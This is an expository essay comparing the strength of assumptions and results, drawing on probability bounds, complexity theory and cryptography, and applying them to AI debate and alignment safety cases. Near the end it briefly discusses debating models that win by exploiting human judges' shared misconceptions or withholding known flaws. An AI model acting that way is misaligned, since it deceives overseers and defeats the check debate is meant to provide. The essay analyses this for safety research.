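# Assumption strength and result strength in theoretical AI alignment research

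## What does it mean for one assumption to be weaker than another?

Theoretical AI alignment researchers try to prove mathematically that a way of training or supervising an AI system leads to the behaviour its designers want. Many of their results are conditional theorems, such as "if A, then the probability of failure is at most b". The assumption A may concern the model, the people who supervise it or mathematics itself. The bound b is the maximum that the theorem guarantees for some quantity, such as error, cost or probability of failure.

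Research on AI debate is a typical case. Two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who may then be able to supervise work that is too long or too difficult to check directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that under certain assumptions the number of human judgements stays constant however large the task becomes. In the paper's example, a human rater would read the same small number of sentences from a legal contract, whatever its length.

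A proof of this kind shows only that b follows from A, not that A is true of a real system. Theorists usually have some freedom in choosing A, and assuming more can let them prove a tighter bound.

### Ordering assumptions by implication

Assumption A is weaker than assumption B if B implies A. A then holds in every situation where B holds, and possibly in others. For example, "this coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time" is weaker than "this coin lands heads exactly half the time".

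Any theorem that follows from the weaker assumption also follows from the stronger one, so adding assumptions can improve the best available bound but never worsen it. The weaker assumption is also at least as likely to be true as the stronger one. Refuting the weaker assumption also refutes the stronger one, but the weaker may still be true if the stronger is false.

The word "strong" can be confusing at first, because researchers want strong results, which guarantee more, but try to avoid strong assumptions, which are harder to satisfy.

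Two assumptions are incomparable if neither implies the other. Many pairs are incomparable, and a theorist cannot determine by logic alone which assumption in such a pair is safer to start from.

### One question, four assumptions

A small problem from probability theory illustrates the tradeoff between assumption strength and result strength with numbers. The problem is to find how likely a quantity is to reach 10 if it is never negative and has an average of 1. The quantity could be the damage from a random error, measured in units of the average damage.

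With no further information, the answer is at most 10%. This is Markov's inequality, which Tate (2026) proves in lecture slides for a Berkeley mathematics course. Outcomes of 10 or more contribute at least 10 times their probability to the average, and all other outcomes contribute at least zero. The average is 1, so the probability cannot exceed 1/10. Nobody can improve this bound without assuming more, because a distribution that gives 10 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise attains it exactly.

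Now suppose that the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is also 1. This excludes the distribution just described, which has a variance of 9. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity exceeds its mean by $v$ or more standard deviations with probability at most $1/(1+v^2)$. A value of 10 is nine standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of a value of 10 or more is at most 1/82, or about 1.2%.

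*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) proves Cantelli's inequality in one line. Let $Z$ be the quantity rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The expression $\left(\frac{1+vZ}{1+v^2}\right)^2$ is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever $Z \ge v$, so the probability that $Z \ge v$ is at most the expression's average. The average of $(1+vZ)^2$ is $1+v^2$, and dividing by $(1+v^2)^2$ gives $1/(1+v^2)$. This bound is exact too, and *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (2010) gives the two-point distribution that attains it. In the present example, that distribution takes the value 10 with probability 1/82 and 8/9 otherwise.

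According to Ion and colleagues, also assuming that the distribution has a single peak multiplies the bound by 4/9. If the distribution is exponential, peaking at zero and declining at a constant proportional rate, no inequality is needed because the probability of reaching 10 is exactly $e^{-10}$, about 0.0045%.

| What one assumes about a non-negative quantity with mean 1 | Chance of reaching 10 | As a frequency |
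|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | at most 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Variance 1 | at most 1.2% | 1 in 82 |
| Variance 1 and a single peak | at most 0.54% | 1 in 185 |
| Exponential distribution | 0.0045% | 1 in 22,000 |

Each row's assumptions imply those in the row above, since an exponential distribution with mean 1 has variance 1 and a single peak. The assumptions grow stronger down the table, and the answer improves by a factor of more than 2,000.

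If the strongest assumption is wrong, the probability it gives can be far too low. The distribution with values 8/9 and 10 has the same mean and variance as the exponential one, so an analyst who measured only those two figures could not tell them apart. But if the two-valued distribution were the true one, the chance of reaching 10 would be about 270 times the exponential figure. How much to rely on the last row therefore depends on how confident one is that the distribution is exponential.

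In the same setting, symmetry and a variance of 1 are incomparable assumptions, because neither implies the other. If the distribution is symmetric around its mean of 1, the quantity can never exceed 2, because every outcome above 2 would need a mirror image below zero. The chance of reaching 10 is therefore zero. Symmetry gives a better bound than a variance of 1 does, but we can't tell from this which assumption is riskier.

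### Vacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous if everyone already knew it held before the proof. The standard example is an error rate of at most 100%. Markov's inequality easily produces vacuous bounds. For example, if a nonnegative quantity has mean 1, the inequality gives a probability of at most 200% that it reaches one half.

Sometimes a result is weak because its assumptions are too weak to prove more. Ion and colleagues include what they call a "trivial inequality", which puts the probability that a quantity falls outside a certain interval at no more than 1. If the interval extends one standard deviation or less to each side of the mean, no proof can improve on this bound without assuming more than the mean and the variance, because a quantity that is always exactly one standard deviation above or below its mean never falls strictly inside the interval.

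In other cases the guarantee is weak because the proof is loose. Ion and colleagues give an example from signal detection involving the probability that a random draw from one group scores no higher than a random draw from another. With normally distributed scores a certain distance apart, this probability is 0.9997. When earlier researchers replaced normality with a weaker assumption about single-peaked distributions, they could guarantee only 0.5, the level of chance. A better inequality raised the guarantee to 0.966. A weak bound is therefore poor evidence that the assumption behind it is too weak, unless some case permitted by the assumption is known to attain the bound.

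### Other ways for a result to be strong

A theorem's strength depends on its coverage as well as the size of its bound. A guarantee for all AI models is stronger than the same guarantee for models of one architecture.

A related distinction is between worst-case guarantees, which hold for every input or every model, and average-case guarantees, which hold on average over a stated distribution. If a model's error rate is at most 1% on average over a set of questions, the model may still be wrong every time on one question in a hundred. A worst-case bound of 1% for each question rules this out and also implies the average-case bound.

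Theorists also care about how resource use or error changes as the problem gets larger. A result can be very strong in this respect and still have no practical effect, as happened recently in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

The input to the 3-SAT problem is a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables, in which every clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows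 more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, along with a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that, a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof.

The new growth rate settles the conjecture but does not speed up any real computation. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every setting below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer's memory could hold an input large enough to benefit.

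### Reductions, and what happens when an assumption fails

ETH mattered because researchers had proved many theorems that assume it, mostly by reduction. In cryptography, a reduction is a proof that anyone who can break scheme S can also solve problem P, so if P is hard, S is secure. Complexity theorists use the word more broadly for any translation that lets a solver for one problem solve another.

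Reducing one problem to another can lose much of the strength of a result. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes that the new 3-SAT algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, even though that problem reduces to 3-SAT, because the reduction adds too many variables. For example, if a reduction turned a problem of size $n$ into a formula with $n^2$ variables, an algorithm with a modestly smaller exponent for the formula could still take far more than $2^n$ steps.

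Fortnow's post also illustrates how assumptions are ordered by strength. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is stronger than ETH and implies it, so the refutation of ETH also refuted SETH. The conjecture that P ≠ NP is weaker than ETH and was not refuted, because an algorithm can take fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps and still be much slower than the polynomial time that would refute P ≠ NP.

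The theorems that began "if ETH is true" remain correct, but they no longer give a reason to believe their conclusions. One of them put a lower limit on the time needed to find large groups of mutually connected points in a network. Computational Complexity points out that the failure of ETH does not make such conclusions false. The limit may still hold, but proving it would require another argument.

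### Completeness and soundness

A theorem about a procedure for checking claims needs bounds on both completeness and soundness. Completeness means an honest party can get a true claim accepted, and soundness means a dishonest party cannot get a false one accepted. Both bounds are needed because a judge could achieve perfect completeness by accepting every claim, or perfect soundness by rejecting every claim.

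Brown-Cohen and colleagues make both requirements precise for debate, with numbers $c$ and $s$ on either side of one half:

- if the claim is true, the honest debater who defends it wins with probability at least $c$, whatever the opponent does;
- if the claim is false, a debater who defends it wins with probability at most $s$ against an honest opponent, again whatever strategy the dishonest side uses.

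The gap between $c$ and $s$ matters more than their exact values, because repetition widens it. If an honest debater wins each run with probability 2/3, the majority verdict of three independent runs is correct with probability 20/27, or about 74%. More runs bring this probability closer to 100%.

Soundness also depends on what one assumes about the cheater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies procedures in which a single AI model, with no opponent, convinces a human verifier. Some of its theorems have statistical soundness, which covers cheaters with unlimited computing power, while others have computational soundness, which covers only cheaters limited to polynomial time. This limit on the cheater is an extra assumption, and it allows a procedure with a constant number of rounds of messages, where the comparable statistical protocol needs more rounds as the computation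 gets deeper.

The same paper makes two incomparable assumptions. The first is that the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The computationally sound protocol then needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε. The second is that the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple algebraic formula, in which case a single query is enough. Neither assumption implies the other, because robustness is a property of the task while low degree is a property of whatever supplies the answers. One query is the better bound, but robustness looks easier to defend for human judgement. Chen and colleagues call it natural there because people make mistakes, and an outcome that depends on a few of their answers means little.

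### Three kinds of assumption in alignment papers

Some assumptions are mathematical conjectures. The computationally sound protocols of Chen and colleagues use cryptographic tools such as hash trees, whose security depends on the unproved assumption that no efficient algorithm can find two inputs with the same hash. A conjecture is true or false regardless of which AI model is in use, so experiments on models are not evidence for or against it. Going unrefuted for a long time is some evidence for a conjecture, though ETH had lasted 27 years.

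Other assumptions are idealizations that researchers know are false in detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle that answers each small question put to it. In their simplest theorems, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. They then allow random answers, which is a weaker assumption because a fixed answer is a special case of a random one. But the answers are still independent of each other, whereas real people often share misconceptions. The useful test of such an idealization is how much the bound worsens when reality departs from it a little, or when the departures all go in the same direction.

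The remaining assumptions are empirical claims about models or people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their results apply in practice only if the debating models can write out reasoning that humans could have judged correct through careful analysis. Chen and colleagues object that debate also requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which "may not be realistic". Researchers can test claims like these, but a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

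A developer who wants to rely on a theorem needs support for every assumption in it, whatever its kind. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with its assumptions listed, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. The supporting evidence may include proofs, experiments and surveys of experts. The paper calls the overall argument "not strong with current techniques".

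We can rarely use implication to rank assumptions of different kinds. For example, a conjecture about hash functions neither implies nor follows from a claim about a model's honesty. A weak assumption also isn't necessarily plausible. ETH is weaker than SETH, but it could still be false.

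## How does cryptography rank its assumptions?

In most pairs of assumptions, neither implies the other, so theorists need other ways to compare them. Cryptographers have worked on this for decades because their security proofs depend on certain problems being hard.

### Why security proofs need unproved assumptions

An attacker who knows a public key can, in principle, try every possible private key until one fits. The scheme is secure only if no method is much faster. Checking whether a key fits is quick, so finding the key is an NP problem, meaning one whose solutions can be checked efficiently. If P = NP, every NP problem can also be solved efficiently, so the attacker can find the key and the scheme is insecure.

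Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, so essentially all cryptographic tools rest on unproved assumptions, as Barak notes in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* (2017). One of the few exceptions is the one-time pad, which needs a new secret key for every message, as long as the message itself.

P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography. It is a worst-case statement, which guarantees only that some instances of a problem are hard. A user needs a way to generate keys that are almost always hard to break.

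### Impagliazzo's five worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds, any of which could be ours as far as anyone knows. It illustrates them with a story about Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem Gauss cannot solve and then showing the class the answer.

The worlds differ mainly in whether one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on almost all inputs.

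| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Gauss solves any problem whose answer Grouse can check | Almost none |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but are hard to find | Grouse may need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss a day | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but one-way functions do not exist | Gauss is stumped, but so is Grouse | Almost none |
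| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Grouse wins | Private-key encryption and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Grouse can agree on a problem and its answer with another pupil while Gauss listens | Nearly everything, including secure electronic voting |

*Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Computational Complexity, 2004) describes Pessiland as a world where we can easily create hard problems, but not hard problems "where we know the solution". Hard problems without known solutions are useless for cryptography, because a legitimate user must know something that an eavesdropper does not.

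The existence of public-key cryptography implies that one-way functions exist, which implies that some NP problems are hard on average, which implies that P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved any of the reverse implications.

### From one-way functions to obfuscation

Reductions connect the tools within each world. Barak lists several tools that exist if and only if one-way functions do, including pseudorandom generators, digital signatures and commitment schemes, which let someone fix a choice now and reveal it later.

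The main evidence that one-way functions exist is the large number of candidates. One candidate comes from hiding a clique, a group of points that are all connected, in a random network. If each pair among $n$ points is connected with probability 1/2, the largest clique that arises by chance has about $2\log n$ points. Someone can hide a larger one by secretly choosing a group of points and connecting them all. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the group if its size is well below $\sqrt{n}$. If finding it is hard, the procedure that turns random bits into such a network is essentially a one-way function, because anyone who could recover the bits could read off the hidden group.

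Public-key encryption has much narrower support. According to Barak, the well-studied schemes fall into only two families. One relies on factoring and discrete logarithms, and the other on noisy problems about codes and lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved in 1989 that the standard kind of proof cannot show that public-key encryption can be built from any one-way function. Even if the one-way function is idealized, an attacker can break any key-exchange protocol built from it in a polynomial number of steps. Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody later lowered that number to about $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of steps the honest users take. Breaking a protocol that Ralph Merkle devised in 1974 takes about that many steps, so the limit cannot be lowered much further.

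Some tools seem to need even stronger assumptions. One is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same length and behaviour a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers sometimes call a world with such tools Obfustopia.

### Naor's test: could anyone show that the assumption is false?

A proof that a scheme is secure under some assumption gives users little guidance if nobody could show that the assumption is false. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) therefore proposed grading assumptions by how hard they would be to refute. The scheme's designer publishes a random puzzle that someone can solve if the assumption is false, and anyone may try to solve it.

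Naor states each assumption with three numbers: the instance size $n$, the attacker's time limit $t$ and the success probability $\varepsilon$. The factoring assumption is that no algorithm can factor a random product of two $n$-bit primes in at most $t$ steps with probability above $\varepsilon$. A larger $t$ or a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the assumption stronger, so "factoring is hard" is a family of assumptions of different strengths.

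The grades are as follows:

- An assumption is efficiently falsifiable if the cost of creating the puzzle and checking an answer grows only polynomially with $n$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Factoring is an example.
- It is falsifiable if these costs may grow with $1/\varepsilon$ instead. The RSA assumption, described below, is an example.
- It is somewhat falsifiable if the checker may have to run the attacker's program. This is the best grade Naor could give to the bare claim that a typical signature scheme is secure, because the attacker may first request signatures on messages of its choice.
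- Some assumptions meet none of these standards.

The difference between the first two grades can be enormous. If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-40}$, then $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is 40, but $1/\varepsilon$ is about a trillion.

The assumption that factoring is hard gets the top grade because of how its puzzle is designed. If one number in a trillion were easy to factor, that could be enough to refute the assumption, but a single random number would almost never be easy. The designer therefore publishes a hash function, which maps long numbers to short ones, and a target value. Any product of two primes that hashes to the target counts as a solution. The puzzle is short, but it gives the solver about a trillion candidates to search for an easy one.

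On this view, a security proof is valuable if it replaces a claim that is hard to refute with one that is easy to refute. For example, a proof that a signature scheme is secure if factoring is hard replaces a claim in the third grade with one in the first.

Naor's grades do not reflect how long people have tried to refute an assumption. They also do not follow logical implication. If A implies B and A is efficiently falsifiable, B may not be, because a solved puzzle that refutes A does not necessarily refute B.

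### Independence from the scheme

Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) wrote *Cryptographic Assumptions* after a sharp increase in new assumptions, many of them hard to separate from the schemes they supported. They built on Naor's classification, and their governing principle is that a hardness assumption should be independent of the construction it is used to prove secure.

Cryptographers distinguish generic assumptions, such as "one-way functions exist", from concrete ones, such as "factoring is hard". Here the concrete assumption implies the generic one, so the generic one is weaker. A theorem that assumes only that some one-way function exists still applies if factoring turns out to be easy, as long as another candidate is one-way. However, constructions based on generic assumptions are often slower. Barak notes that the known ways of building signatures from generic private-key tools are rather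 inefficient.

Cryptographers also distinguish between search and decision assumptions. A search assumption is that no efficient attacker can find a solution, such as the factors of a number. A decision assumption is that no efficient attacker can tell two kinds of data apart, such as encrypted messages and random strings. An attacker who can find the secret behind the data can usually tell the two kinds apart easily, so the decision assumption is usually stronger.

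An assumption's independence from the scheme that uses it matters because it affects what people learn if the assumption fails. If a scheme's security follows from the hardness of factoring, either the scheme is secure or breaking it yields a new factoring algorithm, which mathematicians would value for its own sake. But if the assumption concerns a problem invented for one scheme, breaking that scheme may teach people nothing about other problems.

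Goldwasser and Kalai warn that in the extreme case, "the underlying assumption is that the scheme itself is secure". The theorem for a scheme S is then "if S is secure, S is secure", which is true but useless. Naor had made a similar point with a fictional cryptographer, Alice, whose new signature scheme is secure if nobody can forge a signature after seeing many genuine ones. Her colleague Bob doubts that this assumption is weaker than assuming that the scheme works.

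### RSA and strong RSA

In the RSA problem, an attacker receives an exponent $e$, a target $s$ and a number $N$ that is the product of two large secret primes. The attacker must find $a$ such that $a^e$ leaves remainder $s$ when divided by $N$. In the strong RSA problem, the attacker may also choose the exponent, as long as it is greater than 1.

For example, take $N = 33$ and $s = 5$. If $e = 3$, the only correct answer is 14, because $14^3 = 2744 = 83 \times 33 + 5$. In the strong version, 26 with exponent 7 is also correct, and so are many other pairs.

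Anyone who can solve RSA can solve strong RSA by picking an exponent and solving RSA for it. So if strong RSA is hard, RSA is hard too, and so is factoring, because anyone who knows the factors of $N$ can easily extract roots. Strong RSA is the easiest of the three problems for an attacker, so the assumption that it is hard is the strongest of the three assumptions.

The stronger assumption lets cryptographers prove some fast signature schemes secure without the random oracle model, an idealization described below. In a scheme by Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin, the signer publishes $N$ and a number $t$. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to an odd number $h$ and computes the $h$-th root of $t$ modulo $N$. The message determines which root is needed, so a forger who can choose among messages also has a choice of exponents, which the ordinary RSA assumption does not allow for.

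The scheme has a weakness that the proof's definition of security does not cover. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, point out that someone can pass off another person's signature as their own. Given a signature $\sigma$ on a message with hash $h$, the attacker picks any modulus $N'$, computes $t' = \sigma^h \bmod N'$, and publishes $(N', t')$ as a public key, under which the signature is valid. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent resist this attack.

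### Learning with errors and short integer solution

Two lattice problems offer a similar comparison. Both use arithmetic modulo a number $q$, which means keeping only remainders after division by $q$.

The short integer solution problem (SIS) starts with a matrix $A$ whose columns are random vectors. *Foundations of Lattice Cryptography* (Helminger, 2019) defines the task as finding a nonzero integer vector $z$, with length at most $\beta$, such that $Az = 0$ modulo $q$. Without the length limit, ordinary linear algebra would find a solution quickly.

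In learning with errors (LWE), the secret is a vector $s$. The attacker receives many pairs $(a, b)$ in which $a$ is random and $b$ is the inner product of $a$ and $s$, plus a small random error, modulo $q$. The search version is to find $s$. The decision version is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which $b$ is random. Barak reports that the two versions are equally hard, up to some loss in the parameters.

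A solver for SIS can break LWE. For example, with a one-number secret and $q = 101$, the $a$ values 40 and 19 have the short solution $z = (3, -1)$, because $3 \times 40 - 19 = 101$, which is 0 modulo 101. If the secret is 30 and the errors are $+1$ and $-1$, the $b$ values are 90 and 64. The same combination gives $3 \times 90 - 64 = 206$, which is 4 modulo 101. The result is small because the secret has cancelled out, leaving only a combination of the errors. With random $b$ values, the result could equally well be anything from 0 to 100.

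If LWE is hard, then so is SIS, for suitable parameters, so LWE is the stronger assumption. No one has proved the converse in the same generality. SIS gives one-way functions, hash functions and signatures, which all belong to Minicrypt, one of Impagliazzo's worlds. LWE also gives public-key encryption, which belongs to another of his worlds, Cryptomania, and fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data.

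LWE also has support that many average-case assumptions lack. Oded Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case. LWE is therefore hard on average if no efficient quantum algorithm solves every instance of those problems. This worst-case assumption is logically at least as strong as the LWE assumption, but it requires only that some lattice instances be hard.

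### Assumptions that restrict the attacker

Some proofs assume that attackers will not use certain methods. In the random oracle model, everyone, including the attacker, treats a hash function as a box that returns a random value for each new input and the same value if that input is repeated. Real hash functions are short public programs, so none of them behaves like this. Koblitz and Menezes cite Daniel Bernstein's suggestion to read the model as an assumption that attacks will not exploit any features of the hash function.

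Treating a hash function as a random oracle is a much stronger assumption than the usual ones about hash functions, such as that nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed protocols that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes reply that all such examples are contrived and violate obvious cryptographic principles. They see no strong evidence that proofs that use random oracles have been less reliable than others.

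The generic group model applies the same idea to groups, which are sets of elements with an operation for combining them. The attacker sees only random labels for the elements and must ask an oracle to combine them. Victor Shoup introduced the model and proved that finding a discrete logarithm in a group of prime size $p$ takes about $\sqrt{p}$ steps in this model. Koblitz and Menezes consider it riskier than the random oracle model. The groups used in cryptography have visible structure to exploit, such as the coordinates of points on an elliptic curve, whereas a well-designed hash function has none.

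A proof that avoids one idealization may depend on another. Boneh and Boyen (2007) proved short signatures secure without random oracles under the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption. Their attacker receives $g, g^x, g^{x^2}$ and so on up to $g^{x^q}$, and must produce a number $c$ together with $g^{1/(x+c)}$. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the evidence that this problem is hard came from the generic group model. The extra powers can also help an attacker. Cheon showed that an attacker given $g$, $g^x$ and $g^{x^d}$, where $d$ divides $p-1$, can find the secret $x$ in about $\sqrt{p/d}+\sqrt{d}$ steps. If $p$ is about $2^{256}$ and $d$ about $2^{30}$, the number of steps falls from about $2^{128}$ to about $2^{113}$.

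Knowledge assumptions restrict how an attacker can arrive at an answer. In Naor's example, the attacker receives $g$ and $h = g^x$, where $x$ is secret, and outputs a pair $(g^z, h^z)$. The only apparent way to do this is to choose $z$ first and then compute both powers. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption is that for every efficient program that outputs such pairs, another efficient program outputs the same pairs along with $z$.

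This assumption meets none of Naor's standards. A critic can exhibit a program that outputs valid pairs without revealing $z$, but refuting the assumption also requires showing that no other program could supply $z$, which no puzzle can establish.

### What falsifiable assumptions cannot prove

Cryptographers use assumptions like these partly because, for some goals, the usual proof methods fail without them. A succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG) is a single short message that convinces a verifier of a claim whose ordinary proof may be very long. Gentry and Wichs (2010), in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions*, showed that no black-box reduction can prove a SNARG for NP secure from any falsifiable assumption. Their broad definition of "falsifiable" covers factoring, RSA, LWE and any other assumption that can be stated as a game between an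 attacker and an efficient challenger who can tell whether the attacker won.

A black-box reduction uses the attacker only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. The theorem leaves open proofs that examine the attacker's code, proofs from knowledge assumptions and proofs in the random oracle model, so it does not show that SNARGs are impossible or insecure. Interaction also avoids the barrier, because collision-resistant hash functions are enough for a succinct argument with four messages.

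The original result concerns attackers who choose the false claim after seeing the scheme's public random string. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) extended the barrier to attackers who must choose the claim beforehand, for certain kinds of reduction and when the public string is shorter than the ordinary proof.

Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026) got around these barriers in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* with a new kind of assumption. They assume LWE and another standard cryptographic assumption, along with a common conjecture about randomness in computation. Their new assumption is that a certain weak theory of arithmetic cannot prove the correctness of any efficient method for certifying that some logical truths lack short proofs. If this assumption is false, someone could solve a well-known problem in proof complexity by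 surprisingly simple means. The result thus preserves Goldwasser and Kalai's win-win argument. The reduction uses the attacker's code, and the false claim must be fixed in advance.

### The dispute over new assumptions

Goldreich argues in *On Cryptographic Assumptions* (2013) that every theorem should state the assumption it depends on, so a paper should report "primitive P, assuming A", never just "primitive P". He describes the field as a directed graph of implications, in which some results need several incomparable assumptions at once. He regards a proof in an idealized model as a sanity check for theory, because a design that fails there is certainly bad but one that passes may still fail in reality. He accepts that an engineer who needs a working scheme now may reasonably rely on such a proof.

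Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, complain that newcomers who expect a few well-studied problems instead find a "menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems". In a later survey, they argue that researchers have little incentive to attack these problems. If someone spends a year solving one, the scheme whose security proof depends on it may survive, and its designers may publish a new proof from a slightly different problem. Few people will do such work, so the absence of attacks on an ornate assumption is weak evidence for it. The survey lists several such assumptions that failed once somebody examined them.

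In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) had rejected an earlier, broader critique by Koblitz and Menezes, arguing that it contained basic philosophical flaws and misunderstood theoretical research. But the two sides are closer on the value of proofs than this exchange suggests, since Koblitz and Menezes agree that proofs enforce precision and rule out whole classes of attack.

A strict rule against new assumptions would also have prevented much of modern cryptography. The RSA assumption was new in 1977, and LWE in 2005. Barak imagines a mathematician finding fast algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms in December 1977. People might then have concluded that public-key cryptography was too good to be true and distrusted every later proposal, including those based on lattices.

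Age is therefore a poor criterion for admitting an assumption, though years of failed attacks add support. LWE was simple to state, was not defined in terms of any particular encryption scheme, and came with a reduction from older problems. Unlike Alice's assumption, it would have passed the test of independence when it was first proposed.

### Which criteria apply to AI models and human judges?

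The criterion that an assumption should be independent of the scheme applies directly to alignment research. If a theorem about debate assumes that human judges usually pick the honest debater, it assumes nearly what it is supposed to prove. It is better to assume that people answer short factual questions correctly 95% of the time, because researchers can test that without running a debate and use it to analyze other procedures.

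Naor observed that users are often the weakest link in a system's security and called for falsifiable assumptions about their abilities. For judges, a natural challenge is a set of questions with known answers. The number of questions needed for random testing grows with $1/\varepsilon$, as in Naor's second grade. If a judge errs on one question in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 questions will contain no errors about 37% of the time. Letting testers search a large pool for questions that mislead the judge should work better, for the same reason that Naor's factoring puzzle lets solvers choose from many numbers. Neither approach works on questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the questions developers most want AI to help with.

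Some assumptions about models resemble knowledge assumptions. The assumption "if the model knows of a flaw in an argument, it can explain the flaw to a human" is hard to refute, because a model that doesn't explain a flaw may not know of it. Researchers can test a narrower version by training a model on a fact and then checking whether it reports the fact.

The human-judgment oracle is an idealization like the random oracle, and it can similarly be read as an assumption that debaters will not exploit features of human psychology. By the standard Koblitz and Menezes apply to idealized models, it is closer to the generic group model than to the random oracle, because human judgment has a lot of visible structure, including shared misconceptions and responses to confident language. Training a model to win debates rewards exploiting that structure.

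Other criteria depend on features of mathematical problems that human judges lack. A cryptographer can specify how to draw a random LWE instance, and Regev's reduction ties the difficulty of those instances to that of worst-case lattice problems. No one can specify the distribution of questions that a future AI system will put to its judges, and no known reduction shows that a judge who does well on average will do well on the hardest questions. A cryptographer who loses some confidence in factoring can choose longer keys, but a judge's reliability has no equivalent setting. A long record of failed attacks is also weaker evidence here, because developers keep replacing their models.

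## What is a theorem worth when its bound is too loose to use?

A theorem can rest on an assumption that has withstood decades of attack and still give a bound too loose to use. Cryptographers and learning theorists have proved many such theorems, and they disagree about what these theorems are good for.

### Concrete security and the tightness gap

The first security proofs were asymptotic. They showed that if no polynomial-time algorithm solves problem P, then none breaks scheme S, but users could not work out from them how long a key should be. Concrete security gives numerical bounds on attacks. A scheme has $k$ bits of security if every attack that takes $T$ steps and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ satisfies $T/\varepsilon \geq 2^k$.

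Suppose a reduction turns such an attack into an algorithm that solves P in $T'$ steps with probability $\varepsilon'$. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017), in *Another look at tightness II*, define the tightness gap as

$$\frac{T'/\varepsilon'}{T/\varepsilon}.$$

The reduction is tight if the gap is close to 1. If P takes $2^{128}$ steps to solve and the gap is $2^{40}$, the proof guarantees only that breaking S takes at least $2^{88}$ steps. A gap of $2^k$ lowers the guaranteed security by $k$ bits.

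Nobody is likely to carry out even $2^{96}$ operations soon, but cryptographers usually ask for 128 bits because they expect attacks on the underlying problem to improve. A gap uses up this safety margin in advance. Designers can restore the margin by making P harder, but this makes the keys longer and the scheme slower.

Asymptotic proofs hide the gap because they allow any polynomial loss, even $n^{11}$, which equals $2^{110}$ at $n = 1024$.

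### Where a gap comes from

The RSA full-domain hash signature scheme shows how a gap arises. The signer hashes a message $m$ to a number $H(m)$ and publishes the $e$-th root of $H(m)$ modulo $N$. The proof assumes that the RSA problem is hard and treats the hash function as a random oracle.

The reduction receives a number $y$ and must use a forger to find its $e$-th root. It also answers the forger's hash queries. For most messages it picks a random $x$ and answers $H(m) = x^e$, so $x$ is a valid signature that it can provide on request. For one message it answers $H(m) = y \cdot x^e$. A forged signature on that message equals $x$ times the $e$-th root of $y$, so dividing by $x$ gives the root.

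The reduction has to guess beforehand which message the forger will choose. If the forger makes $2^{60}$ hash queries, the guess is right about once in $2^{60}$ attempts, so the proof loses 60 bits of security.

In 2003 Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang avoided nearly all of this loss with a small change. Their signer picks a random bit $b$ for each message and signs $H(b, m)$, always using the same bit for the same message. For each message, the reduction can now set up the two possible hashes so that it has the root of one and the other contains $y$. It can therefore sign any message the forger requests. The forger cannot tell which hash is which, so half of its forgeries reveal the root of $y$. The gap is a factor of about 2, or one bit of security.

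It is hard to see how the extra bit could make forgery $2^{59}$ times harder. Two researchers who cowrote *Another look at tightness II* had argued informally that the gap for the original scheme is no cause for concern. If they are right, the 60 bits reflect a limitation of the proof rather than a weakness of the scheme.

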